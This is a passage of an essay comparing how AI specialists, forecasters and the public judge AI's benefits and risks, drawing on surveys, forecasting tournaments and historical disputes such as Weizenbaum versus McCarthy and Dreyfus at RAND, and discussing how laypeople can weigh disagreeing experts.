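| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More concerned about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The specialists expected far more good from AI than the public did, but they were as concerned as the public about false information and bias, and just as keen to have more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Someone can expect AI to transform medicine and still want the government to supervise it. Majorities of both groups, however, had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

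The groups also disagreed about which jobs were at risk. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers, but 62% of the specialists expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

Pew Research Center found its specialists by listing people who had spoken or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading research meeting, to a finance summit in New York and a conference on fairness and accountability. Pew emailed 7,933 people who appeared to live in the United States, and about 13% of them completed the survey. It could weight the public's answers to match the American population, but it couldn't do the same for the specialists because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI specialists. The 56% therefore describes only the specialists who replied. Enthusiasts may have been more likely than others to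 respond, but so may people with grievances.

The specialists' average depends partly on the ratio of men to women who replied, since 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The average was 56%, so roughly three-quarters of the respondents must have been men. If the sample had included equal numbers of men and women, and they had given the same answers, the average would have been about 50%. That is still nearly three times the public's figure, so the imbalance between men and women can't explain the overall gap.

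Specialists' views also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Company employees may know about precautions that outsiders can't see, but they also have reasons to think well of their employer, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

### An old gap in a new report

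The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), highlights a gap of 50 percentage points between experts and the public over AI's effect on jobs. The gap comes from Pew's 2024 figures of 73% and 23%, according to a footnote in the report.

Press coverage made the finding sound more recent than it was. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* described a growing gap between AI insiders and everyone else. One survey of specialists can't show that a gap has widened, and models changed so much between 2024 and 2026 that either group might now answer differently.

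Newer surveys mostly cover the public alone. In a 2025 survey across all 50 American states, 41% of people said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure. Opinion of AI is often more favorable in other countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025, and 59% agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, although 52% said the products made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia. Pew surveyed only Americans, so its findings about "the public" may not apply elsewhere.

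Newer surveys by Elon University asked both experts and the American public how AI would affect human abilities by 2035. The public was more likely than experts to expect harm to decision-making (48% vs. 30%), but about equally likely to expect harm to mental well-being (55% vs. 53%).

### Seventy-one imagined futures

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), a study by researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April, but its answers date from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Petrova (2026) reported on the study in July in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

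Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) describe the methods and main results in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, an earlier version of the paper. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about the next ten years, such as that AI will create many jobs or that it will consider humans a threat. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

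| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Petrova's phrase "radically different" overstates how much these averages differ. Even the researchers rated the list slightly negatively overall, probably because it included some grim possibilities. The differences between groups were also modest compared with the variation within each group.

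Brauner and colleagues estimated how each group combined risk and benefit into an overall verdict. A researcher who saw ten points more risk than a colleague, and the same benefit, gave a verdict about two points lower. Among the public, the same difference in perceived risk went with a verdict 3.6 points lower. Researchers weighted benefit about three times as heavily as risk, and the public weighted it about twice as heavily.

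The public was more negative than the researchers mainly because it saw more risk and less benefit in the same futures. The researchers also gave less weight to risk, but the published numbers don't support this as an explanation of the average gap. Putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit into the researchers' formula gives a verdict of about −20, the same as the public's actual verdict, because the formula's lower baseline cancels out its smaller weight on risk. The disagreement over risk and benefit may be factual, though a person's values also affect whether she calls an AI tutor or an AI judge a benefit.

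The researchers were a convenience sample, recruited through the authors' contacts and public email lists. Eleven of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic.

### Researchers who fear catastrophe

Researchers can be optimistic about AI overall and still fear a disaster. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

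AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organization, tested whether people with a proven forecasting record would agree with them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest domain experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams. The two groups' median forecasts about AI for the year 2100 were far apart.

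| By 2100 | Domain experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. One would normally expect people who exchange evidence honestly to come closer to agreement.

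Superforecasters and domain experts may have started from different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters often begin with how often similar things have happened, and past predictions of the end of the world have all failed. A domain expert may reply that no earlier technology could act on its own, so the past is not a fair comparison. Selection could also explain some of the gap, since people who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to become experts on that danger. If so, correcting a mistake about AI would not be enough to persuade the other side.

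A later FRI project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. By the end, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, close to where they had begun. The organizers looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap, but found none that would close more than a small part of it.

If risk is chance times harm, even the superforecasters' figure implies a large risk. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people equals about 30 million expected deaths. People on both sides of the tournament could have agreed that the danger justified precautions, even though their estimates of it differed by a factor of eight.

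### Checking the forecasts

No one can yet check a forecast about 2100, but by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of those 38 questions were about AI performance. Three covered benchmarks, and the fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

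| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups had given each of these results less than a 50% chance, but the domain experts' forecasts were closer every time. This does not necessarily mean that their view of AI risk also deserves more trust.

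The climate questions weaken that inference. The domain experts expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In both fields they expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their success on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress as much as knowledge of AI.

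Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change, or that existing trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

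People who forecast the tournament's short-range questions well were no more or less worried about extinction than people who forecast them badly. The organizers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range fears to trust, but these results can't settle the disagreement about 2100 in favour of either group.

### A condition that had already been met

FRI's 2025 study of biological risk shows why it matters when experts underestimate AI's progress. In it, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

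Most of the specialists did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030. FRI and SecureBio then ran the comparison, and the results suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The risk may therefore already have been present when the specialists made their forecasts.

The danger itself may not have increased fivefold, because the specialists had to guess how much a high score on written questions would help an attacker. They may have underestimated what models could answer and, judging by the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, overestimated how much the answers would help. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4% when they assumed compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models.

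### What the public expects

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts on AI and related subjects, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The superforecasters' answers have mostly been close to the experts', though they predict somewhat slower progress where they differ. The public's answers have been further from the experts'. In the comparison Stanford HAI published in 2026, the public's forecasts about AI's capabilities matched the experts' only 9% of the time. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

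The experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would be as important as technologies like electricity by 2040, with a gap of 30 percentage points. They also expected 30% of American adults to use an AI companion every day by then, while the public expected 20%. The AI Index's list of highlights mistakenly states that experts expect AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030. The chapter gives 18%, compared with 10% for the public.

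The public expects less from AI than experts do but worries more about it. This is evidence against the view that the public is frightened because it has absorbed exaggerated claims about what AI will soon do. People can believe that AI will never be very intelligent and still expect their employers to replace them with it.

The experts' forecasts about mathematics in general have looked more accurate than the public's. Their forecast for AI's score on a set of very hard problems by 2030 was 25 points higher, and AI systems made rapid progress in mathematics during 2026. But the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts, the public's forecast was more accurate on that question. A single event can't show that the public had good reasons for its forecast, and people who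 know less about how hard those problems are might well give a higher figure.

### The deficit argument

Scientists and officials have often assumed that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. Critics call this the deficit model, since it explains distrust by a lack of knowledge. Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The public is more worried about AI than AI specialists are.
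2. The public knows less about AI.
3. The lack of knowledge causes the extra worry.
4. The specialists' level of worry is about right.
5. So the public should learn more about AI, and its worry would then fall to about the right level.

Pew's figures support the claim that the public is more worried than AI experts in general, and especially about jobs. They don't support it for false information or bias. The domain experts in the tournament were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were, so people who know more about AI aren't always less afraid of it.

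Specialists know more than the public about how AI works. Karpathy's point that many people judge AI by weaker models may also help explain why the public expects slower progress. But specialists don't necessarily know more about everything that determines AI's effects. For example, how a company divides the savings from automation depends on business and politics, and a neural network researcher may have no more expertise in those than a layperson.

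Pew's own sample of specialists gives reason to doubt that ignorance causes the worry. Although everyone in the sample worked on AI, women were 27 points less likely than men to expect a positive effect on the country. They were closer to men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect, than to their male colleagues. The women may have worked in different parts of the field, such as the study of AI's social effects, but that would give them a different kind of knowledge rather than none. Slovic and others found a similar pattern in the 1990s, when female physical scientists rated the risks of nuclear technology higher than their male counterparts did.

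The specialists' level of worry may not be right either. They chose to work in AI, so they were probably hopeful about it from the start, and many earn their living from it. Some of the gap between them and the public may not be disagreement. Three-quarters of the specialists expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public, and both groups could be right, because AI may affect an engineer differently from a cashier.

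Defenders of the deficit argument can reply that specialists' interests don't make them wrong, and can fairly point out that specialists predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. But nobody has yet scored the specialists' forecasts of AI's effect on the country, and faster progress than expected could as easily make that effect worse as better.

### Does knowing more make people keener?

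The argument also predicts that people who know more about AI will view it more favourably. In 2008 Nick Allum and his colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science in general had slightly more positive attitudes to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI are less wary of it. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. In the United States, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, while concern about it had grown since 2021. But people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and AI itself changed a great deal in those years, so the growth in concern may not be due to greater knowledge.

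Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel published the most direct test in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025. In data from several countries and six further studies, people who scored lower on questions about how AI works were usually more willing to use it. Most people the researchers had asked beforehand predicted that those who understood AI better would be more willing.

Tully and her colleagues traced this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works may feel awe when it writes a poem, while someone who knows about training data and word probabilities is less impressed. The effect was strongest for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing a poem or giving emotional support. It weakened or disappeared for tasks such as analysing data, which people already expect machines to do.

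The people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they thought it less capable, less ethical and more frightening for humanity. This contradicts the deficit argument about willingness to use AI but partly agrees with it about fear. The result is therefore more mixed than the common reading, that knowledge makes people more wary. Pew asked mostly about hopes and worries, so its results don't conflict with these.

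The finding also gives people who want to teach the public about AI a reason to be clear about whether they aim to improve understanding or increase sales. A good course might leave students less afraid of AI and less inclined to use it, and so achieve the first aim but not the second.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Sometimes it is the experts who lack knowledge. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the Cumbrian sheep farmers whom Collins and Evans count as contributory experts. In May 1986, rain had deposited radioactive caesium on their fells. In June the British government banned the sale of sheep from the area and told farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. Officials then extended it indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended in 2012.

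The scientists wrongly applied what they knew about clay soils, which lock caesium in so that plants soon stop absorbing it. The Cumbrian fells are largely acid peat, where grass continues to take up caesium, and the sheep kept eating the contaminated grass. The farmers couldn't have explained the chemistry, but they knew how greatly the ground varied from one valley to the next, and they saw the scientists treat it as uniform.

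On other matters the farmers knew what was wrong with the scientists' plans. Scientists advised them to keep sheep longer on the less contaminated valley grass, but the farmers knew that there was too little of it and that overgrazing it would harm the flock in later years. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with a mineral that absorbs caesium. The farmers said that sheep used to open fells would lose condition in pens and spoil the comparison. The scientists eventually abandoned the experiment, largely for the reason the farmers had given.

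Wynne concluded that the farmers distrusted experts because they had watched them make confident announcements and then quietly reverse them, not because they failed to understand science. Many also remembered the 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear plant and suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Officials denied it, but measurements later indicated that about half of the caesium in the area had come from Windscale and weapons tests.

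The case is strong evidence that lay people can know things that experts need, but it doesn't show that lay opinion is generally reliable. The farmers were right about sheep, grass and the local landscape, which they worked with every day, but they depended on scientists to measure the caesium. Most people in a national survey lack that kind of direct experience. In a Pew survey, 33% of Americans said AI would mean fewer jobs for truck drivers, but very few of them can have driven a truck. Drivers might know things about loading, breakdowns and bad weather that the AI specialists had overlooked, just as radiologists knew about parts of their job that Hinton had missed. They might also underestimate how fast the software is improving, and Pew's figures can't show whether either is true.

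## How cautious experts are received

Experts who urge caution about AI often meet resistance, as the Cumbrian farmers did when scientists penned the sheep despite their warning that this would spoil the experiment. The kind of resistance depends on what the experts are warning about.

Experts who warn that AI is unreliable tend to get different replies from those who warn that it is dangerous. If a pharmacist says that a chatbot leaves out drug interactions, people can tell her that she tried the wrong model or that the next one will be better. That reply doesn't work against a virologist who says that the same chatbot could help someone make a weapon, because a better model might be more dangerous. The virologist's critics are more likely to say that she is exaggerating or to ask what she gains from the warning.

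The two warnings can overlap. A chatbot that gives bad advice in an emergency is dangerous because it is unreliable.

### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. A general habit of trusting experts doesn't help, because the layperson would then trust both, and they can't both be right. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who didn't see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

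Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that such a novice might use. The table applies them to disputes over AI.

| Kind of evidence | Where a member of the public can find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Interviews, essays and debates | He can't check the technical claims |
| Agreement from other experts | Surveys and open letters | The experts may have copied one another |
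| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Posts, degrees and prizes | Prize-winners disagree with each other |
| Interests and biases | Employers, investments and funding | Most of the experts have some |
| Track record | Old predictions | Many warnings can't be checked yet |

A novice who can't follow a debate between two experts can still learn something from it. If one expert always has an answer to objections and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

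Counting experts is harder than it looks. Suppose the novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears it from an expert who is right 80% of the time. He should now be 80% sure of it. If a second expert, equally reliable, reached the same view independently, he should be about 94% sure. If the second expert believes whatever the first one says, he should stay at 80%. In Goldman's analysis, the second opinion adds something only if

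P(second agrees | first believes the claim, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes the claim, and it is false)

AI researchers read the same papers, and many work for the same few companies, so 1,000 signatures on an open letter are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent opinions. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's rule, that a mere follower's agreement adds no evidence, does not always hold. The agreement might count for something if, for example, the follower chose carefully whom to follow.

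Comparing experts' credentials doesn't settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks such fears are nonsense.

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to tell. A novice who sees an expert get many such predictions right can infer that the expert knows something the novice doesn't.

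This test works well for claims about what AI can't do. If an expert says that no program will translate a novel well by 2030, readers can check in 2030. The test works badly for warnings of catastrophe, because by the time a warning has clearly proved right, it may be too late to act on it. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence against a danger that may take decades to arrive.

Some philosophers think the whole approach is a mistake, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for abandoning it. But voters and patients still have to decide whom to believe, and in several disputes over AI they can read what the experts wrote to each other.

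### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist. It often restated a person's remark as a question, a technique that The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* traces to Rogerian psychotherapy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He was even more disturbed when some psychiatrists proposed using programs like it to treat patients.

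His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced it to a short argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976):

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems.
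3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

The first premise is about harm and the second is about what computers can do, so Weizenbaum was giving both kinds of warning. Buchanan doubted the first premise, pointing out that we sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, for instance when we vote.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was much more hostile. In an early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He wrote that the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, although he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it that way.

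McCarthy sent Weizenbaum a fuller draft that listed the book's main points as he saw them, including that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he had written nearly the opposite and saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach. He claimed instead that a computer can't grow up as a person does, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.

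McCarthy answered that claim in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He pointed out that people who can neither see nor hear may come to understand the world much as others do, despite having very different experiences. Their example shows that a mind can do without a lot of ordinary experience, but not that a computer could, because these people still have human bodies and live among other people.

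The draft also attacked Weizenbaum's motives. It linked the book to the politics of the "new left" and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the first charge to calling someone a "commie" and described the second as "bizarre and absurd".

McCarthy then agreed that the remark about the new left wasn't central, and said he would drop it unless he could make it clearer. He also withdrew a claim that science is the main source of knowledge, after Weizenbaum asked whether science was how he knew that his children were his. He offered to debate at MIT and wanted to leave politics and appointments out of it.

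Weizenbaum used the same tactic. He told McCarthy that the draft showed a preoccupation with power, and McCarthy complained, with some justification, that the book discredited ideas by associating them with the Defense Department.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less about whether to build programs for treating patients than their tone suggests. McCarthy knew of no such program that he would support, and he thought that work on one was premature. But Weizenbaum had called such work obscene, and McCarthy feared that people would use that word to stop research. He reasonably asked how a graduate student could tell in advance which projects were obscene. When Weizenbaum suggested that some objections need no explanation, Buchanan similarly argued that the public can't make an informed decision about stopping research if scientists don't give their reasons.

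Other readers were kinder than McCarthy. Buchanan disliked the book's "anti-rationalism" and backbiting but thought it deserved discussion. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, found both "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in it. In a September message, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that Lederberg seemed to have revised his review partly in response to comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his.

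Weizenbaum warned that governments would use speech recognition to eavesdrop, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that the US National Security Agency was using it to search recorded calls. It is harder to say whether he was right about therapy. Many people now confide in chatbots, and researchers still disagree about how much harm or good this does them.

In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book about Japan's plan to build intelligent computers, for The New York Review of Books. He cited what the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had claimed for their field in 1958, which is the kind of evidence Goldman would later recommend. Feigenbaum and McCorduck began their reply in the same magazine by calling him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without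 producing the machines they had promised.

### Dreyfus at RAND

Hubert Dreyfus gave the other kind of warning, that AI could not do what its builders claimed. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him for the summer of 1965, expecting an impartial critic. Dreyfus instead wrote "Alchemy and AI", a report that compared AI researchers to people trying to turn lead into gold. Armer held it back for a while, then decided that he shouldn't withhold it just because he disliked its conclusion.

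Simon predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus argued that such predictions would fail because human skill doesn't consist of following rules. He also noted that a ten-year-old had beaten a leading chess program.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a rebuttal dismissing a third of the report as gossip and saying Dreyfus had taken every quotation out of context. Simon said he resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". His complaint was partly about credentials, since RAND's name gave readers who couldn't judge the argument a reason to take it seriously.

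In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new MIT chess program, and Dreyfus lost. A computing society's bulletin ran a gleeful headline about the result. Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess, only that none yet played it well. The match refuted a stronger claim than he had made, much as McCarthy, in his draft, had objected to a stronger claim than Weizenbaum's.

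Dreyfus was right about the timetable. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. He was also right that programs made of explicit rules would struggle with common sense and with skills that people can't explain. But he had implied that AI would soon reach limits it couldn't pass, and it later passed many of them. The computer that won in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions and had nothing like a grandmaster's intuition.

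The stories about how people treated Dreyfus are anecdotal. He recalled that colleagues in AI at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Weizenbaum remembered much the same and said that he had made a point of eating with Dreyfus in public. Weizenbaum disagreed with Dreyfus about AI, so he had little reason to invent a story in his favour, but both accounts are memories of one university. They also leave out how provocative Dreyfus had been. Simon told him that people he attacked in his writing were likely to retaliate.

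### Twenty-five Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal criticised what they called "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. They objected to how the companies were using the technology, whereas Dreyfus had said that it didn't work.

James Maynard, one of the signatories, told NPR that the episode could have shown what people and AI can do together, but that human decisions turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle". OpenAI had begun its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the million-dollar problems. NPR put the cost of computing the solution at roughly $6 million to $10 million. Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped his collaborator, who worked for its rival Anthropic.

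OpenAI responded on 21 September by creating an advisory group of mathematicians to help it review and share new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the statement. The company said the group would not advise it on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics".

This was a far more polite reception than Dreyfus or Weizenbaum got. A Fields Medal probably helped, because it is hard to dismiss the world's most honoured mathematicians as ignorant of mathematics. An advisory group might make the next proof easier to read, but it has no authority to stop the company from again racing other mathematicians to a result, which is the conduct that had caused much of the trouble.

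### Warnings of catastrophe

Some warnings have won wide support. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio joined politicians, religious leaders and entertainers in signing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

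Other people suspect a sales pitch or a lobbying campaign. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's neural network research, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt competitors who give their models away. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which didn't fit Ng's theory. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it.

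Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in January 2026 that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by telling stories about doom. He also thought that company leaders who ask governments for regulation have a conflict of interest. Most leading AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips, so Huang's interest in avoiding a slowdown was at least as strong as those leaders' interest in regulation.

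Politicians have also dismissed the warnings without accusing anyone of profiting from them. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Someone could hold that view about priorities and still believe the risk is real.

These remarks come from prominent people and aren't a representative sample, so they can't show whether support, suspicion or dismissal is the most common response. In many of them, the speaker answers a warning by talking about the person who gave it.

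### The argument from vested interest

The reasoning behind such replies is usually something like this:

1. The expert has a stake in the question.
2. Stakes bias judgment.
3. So we should discount what she says.

The first premise is often true. A novelist who says that AI writes badly may be worried about her income, and a safety researcher may find it easier to raise money if people are afraid. McCarthy made this kind of argument when he connected Weizenbaum's book with jobs at MIT.

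There is also good evidence for the second premise. Goldman cites research by Friedberg and colleagues on published studies of new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this difference may have come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs, but it would be surprising if none of it were due to bias.

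A listener should give an expert's warning less weight if she profits from alarm, but people often conclude that she is wrong, which doesn't follow. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. If an expert would warn him 90% of the time about a dangerous system and 10% of the time about a safe one, her warning should raise his estimate to 50%. If she profits from alarm and would warn him 60% of the time about a safe system, with the same 90% for a dangerous one, her warning should raise it only to about 14%. If she would warn him 90% of the time either way, his estimate should stay at 10%, since her bias gives him no reason to lower it.

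The discount also has to apply to both sides. Goldman says a novice with nothing else to go on should prefer the unbiased expert when only one of the two has a stake. Disputes over AI are rarely like that, since people who promote AI may own shares in AI companies, work for them or have spent their careers building AI. In *Living with Ignorance* (2016), Guerrero asks whether the novice's situation is hopeless if all the experts may have biases or interests of their own.

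A complaint is more credible when experts with different interests make it. Buckmaster, who criticised OpenAI's paper, had lost a race to the company, but the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, made much the same criticism.

People with a stake in a question can also know a lot about it. The radiologists who could have corrected Hinton in 2016 had an interest in keeping their jobs, but a medical student who ignored them for that reason would have missed the best information available.

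Novices find it harder to discount a bias when a whole field shares it. Goldman suggests that researchers in a field may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they compete with other fields for money. Both people who study the dangers of AI and people who build it could do this, which would make agreement within either group weaker evidence than it seems.

Readers can avoid some of these difficulties by reading the argument itself, if they can follow it. Anyone could compare McCarthy's summary with page 210 of Weizenbaum's book, and the result did not depend on who had a job at stake.

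### Out of date, or moving the goalposts

People also dismiss cautious experts by saying that their experience is out of date. This criticism of Dreyfus was fair when it came to chess. His 1965 report reasonably said that programs played badly, but by 1967 one could beat him, so that assessment was out of date. The criticism didn't apply to his main argument about rules and skill, which didn't depend on how well programs played at the time.

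The same charge would be unfair to the mathematicians who criticised OpenAI's paper. The paper had come out that month, Gómez-Serrano uses AI regularly, and Buckmaster and his collaborator had used OpenAI's chatbot on the same problem.

Another charge is that sceptics change their standard whenever a machine meets it. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, did this with chess. He speculated in a 1979 book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

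He had changed his standard, but he said so openly and had a good reason. Deep Blue could play chess and do almost nothing else, which showed that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. People who change their standard without admitting it should worry us, because no evidence could then count against them.

Just after an AI produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, Maynard told NPR that it "wasn't about only answering this problem" but about the human understanding behind it. This requirement was not new, though it would be easy to accuse him of inventing it in response to the AI's answer. Mathematicians had made the same complaint in 1976, when human colleagues used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem.

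### Experiments on trust

The disputes above show how particular people reacted to particular experts. Experiments can test more carefully what makes people trust or stop trusting an expert.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Each watched a video of a technician performing the scan, in which he made either two mistakes, such as losing track of the vein, or none. To check his work, he used a reference book, asked an AI system for help, or had an AI system monitor him throughout. He corrected any mistakes, so the final scan was always satisfactory.

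The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advisers, for a total of 323 participants. Those who had seen the expert make mistakes rated him lower on all eight questions, which covered his expertise, honesty and goodwill, and whether they would use him again. Among the 219 participants who had seen an AI system, the expert's mistakes did not significantly affect trust in the AI.

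This result need not reflect a bias in favour of machines, because participants had no reason to trust the AI less. The study was designed so that the AI never made a mistake, and the AI had caught the expert's mistake. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect on trust in the human was larger than the effect on trust in the AI, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

The result still matters for experts who work alongside AI. Patients could see the technician lose the vein, but if the AI had made a hidden mistake, they would not have known to blame it. People who judge both only by visible mistakes will therefore tend to judge the human more harshly.

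Asking for help did not seem to lower the technician's rating for expertise. His average rating was 4.6 when he used the book, 5.0 when he asked the AI and 5.7 when the AI monitored him automatically. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. But he checked his work in some way in every version, so the experiment can't show how he would have been rated if he had carried on confidently without checking. The advisers' ratings hardly varied with how AI came into the conversation.

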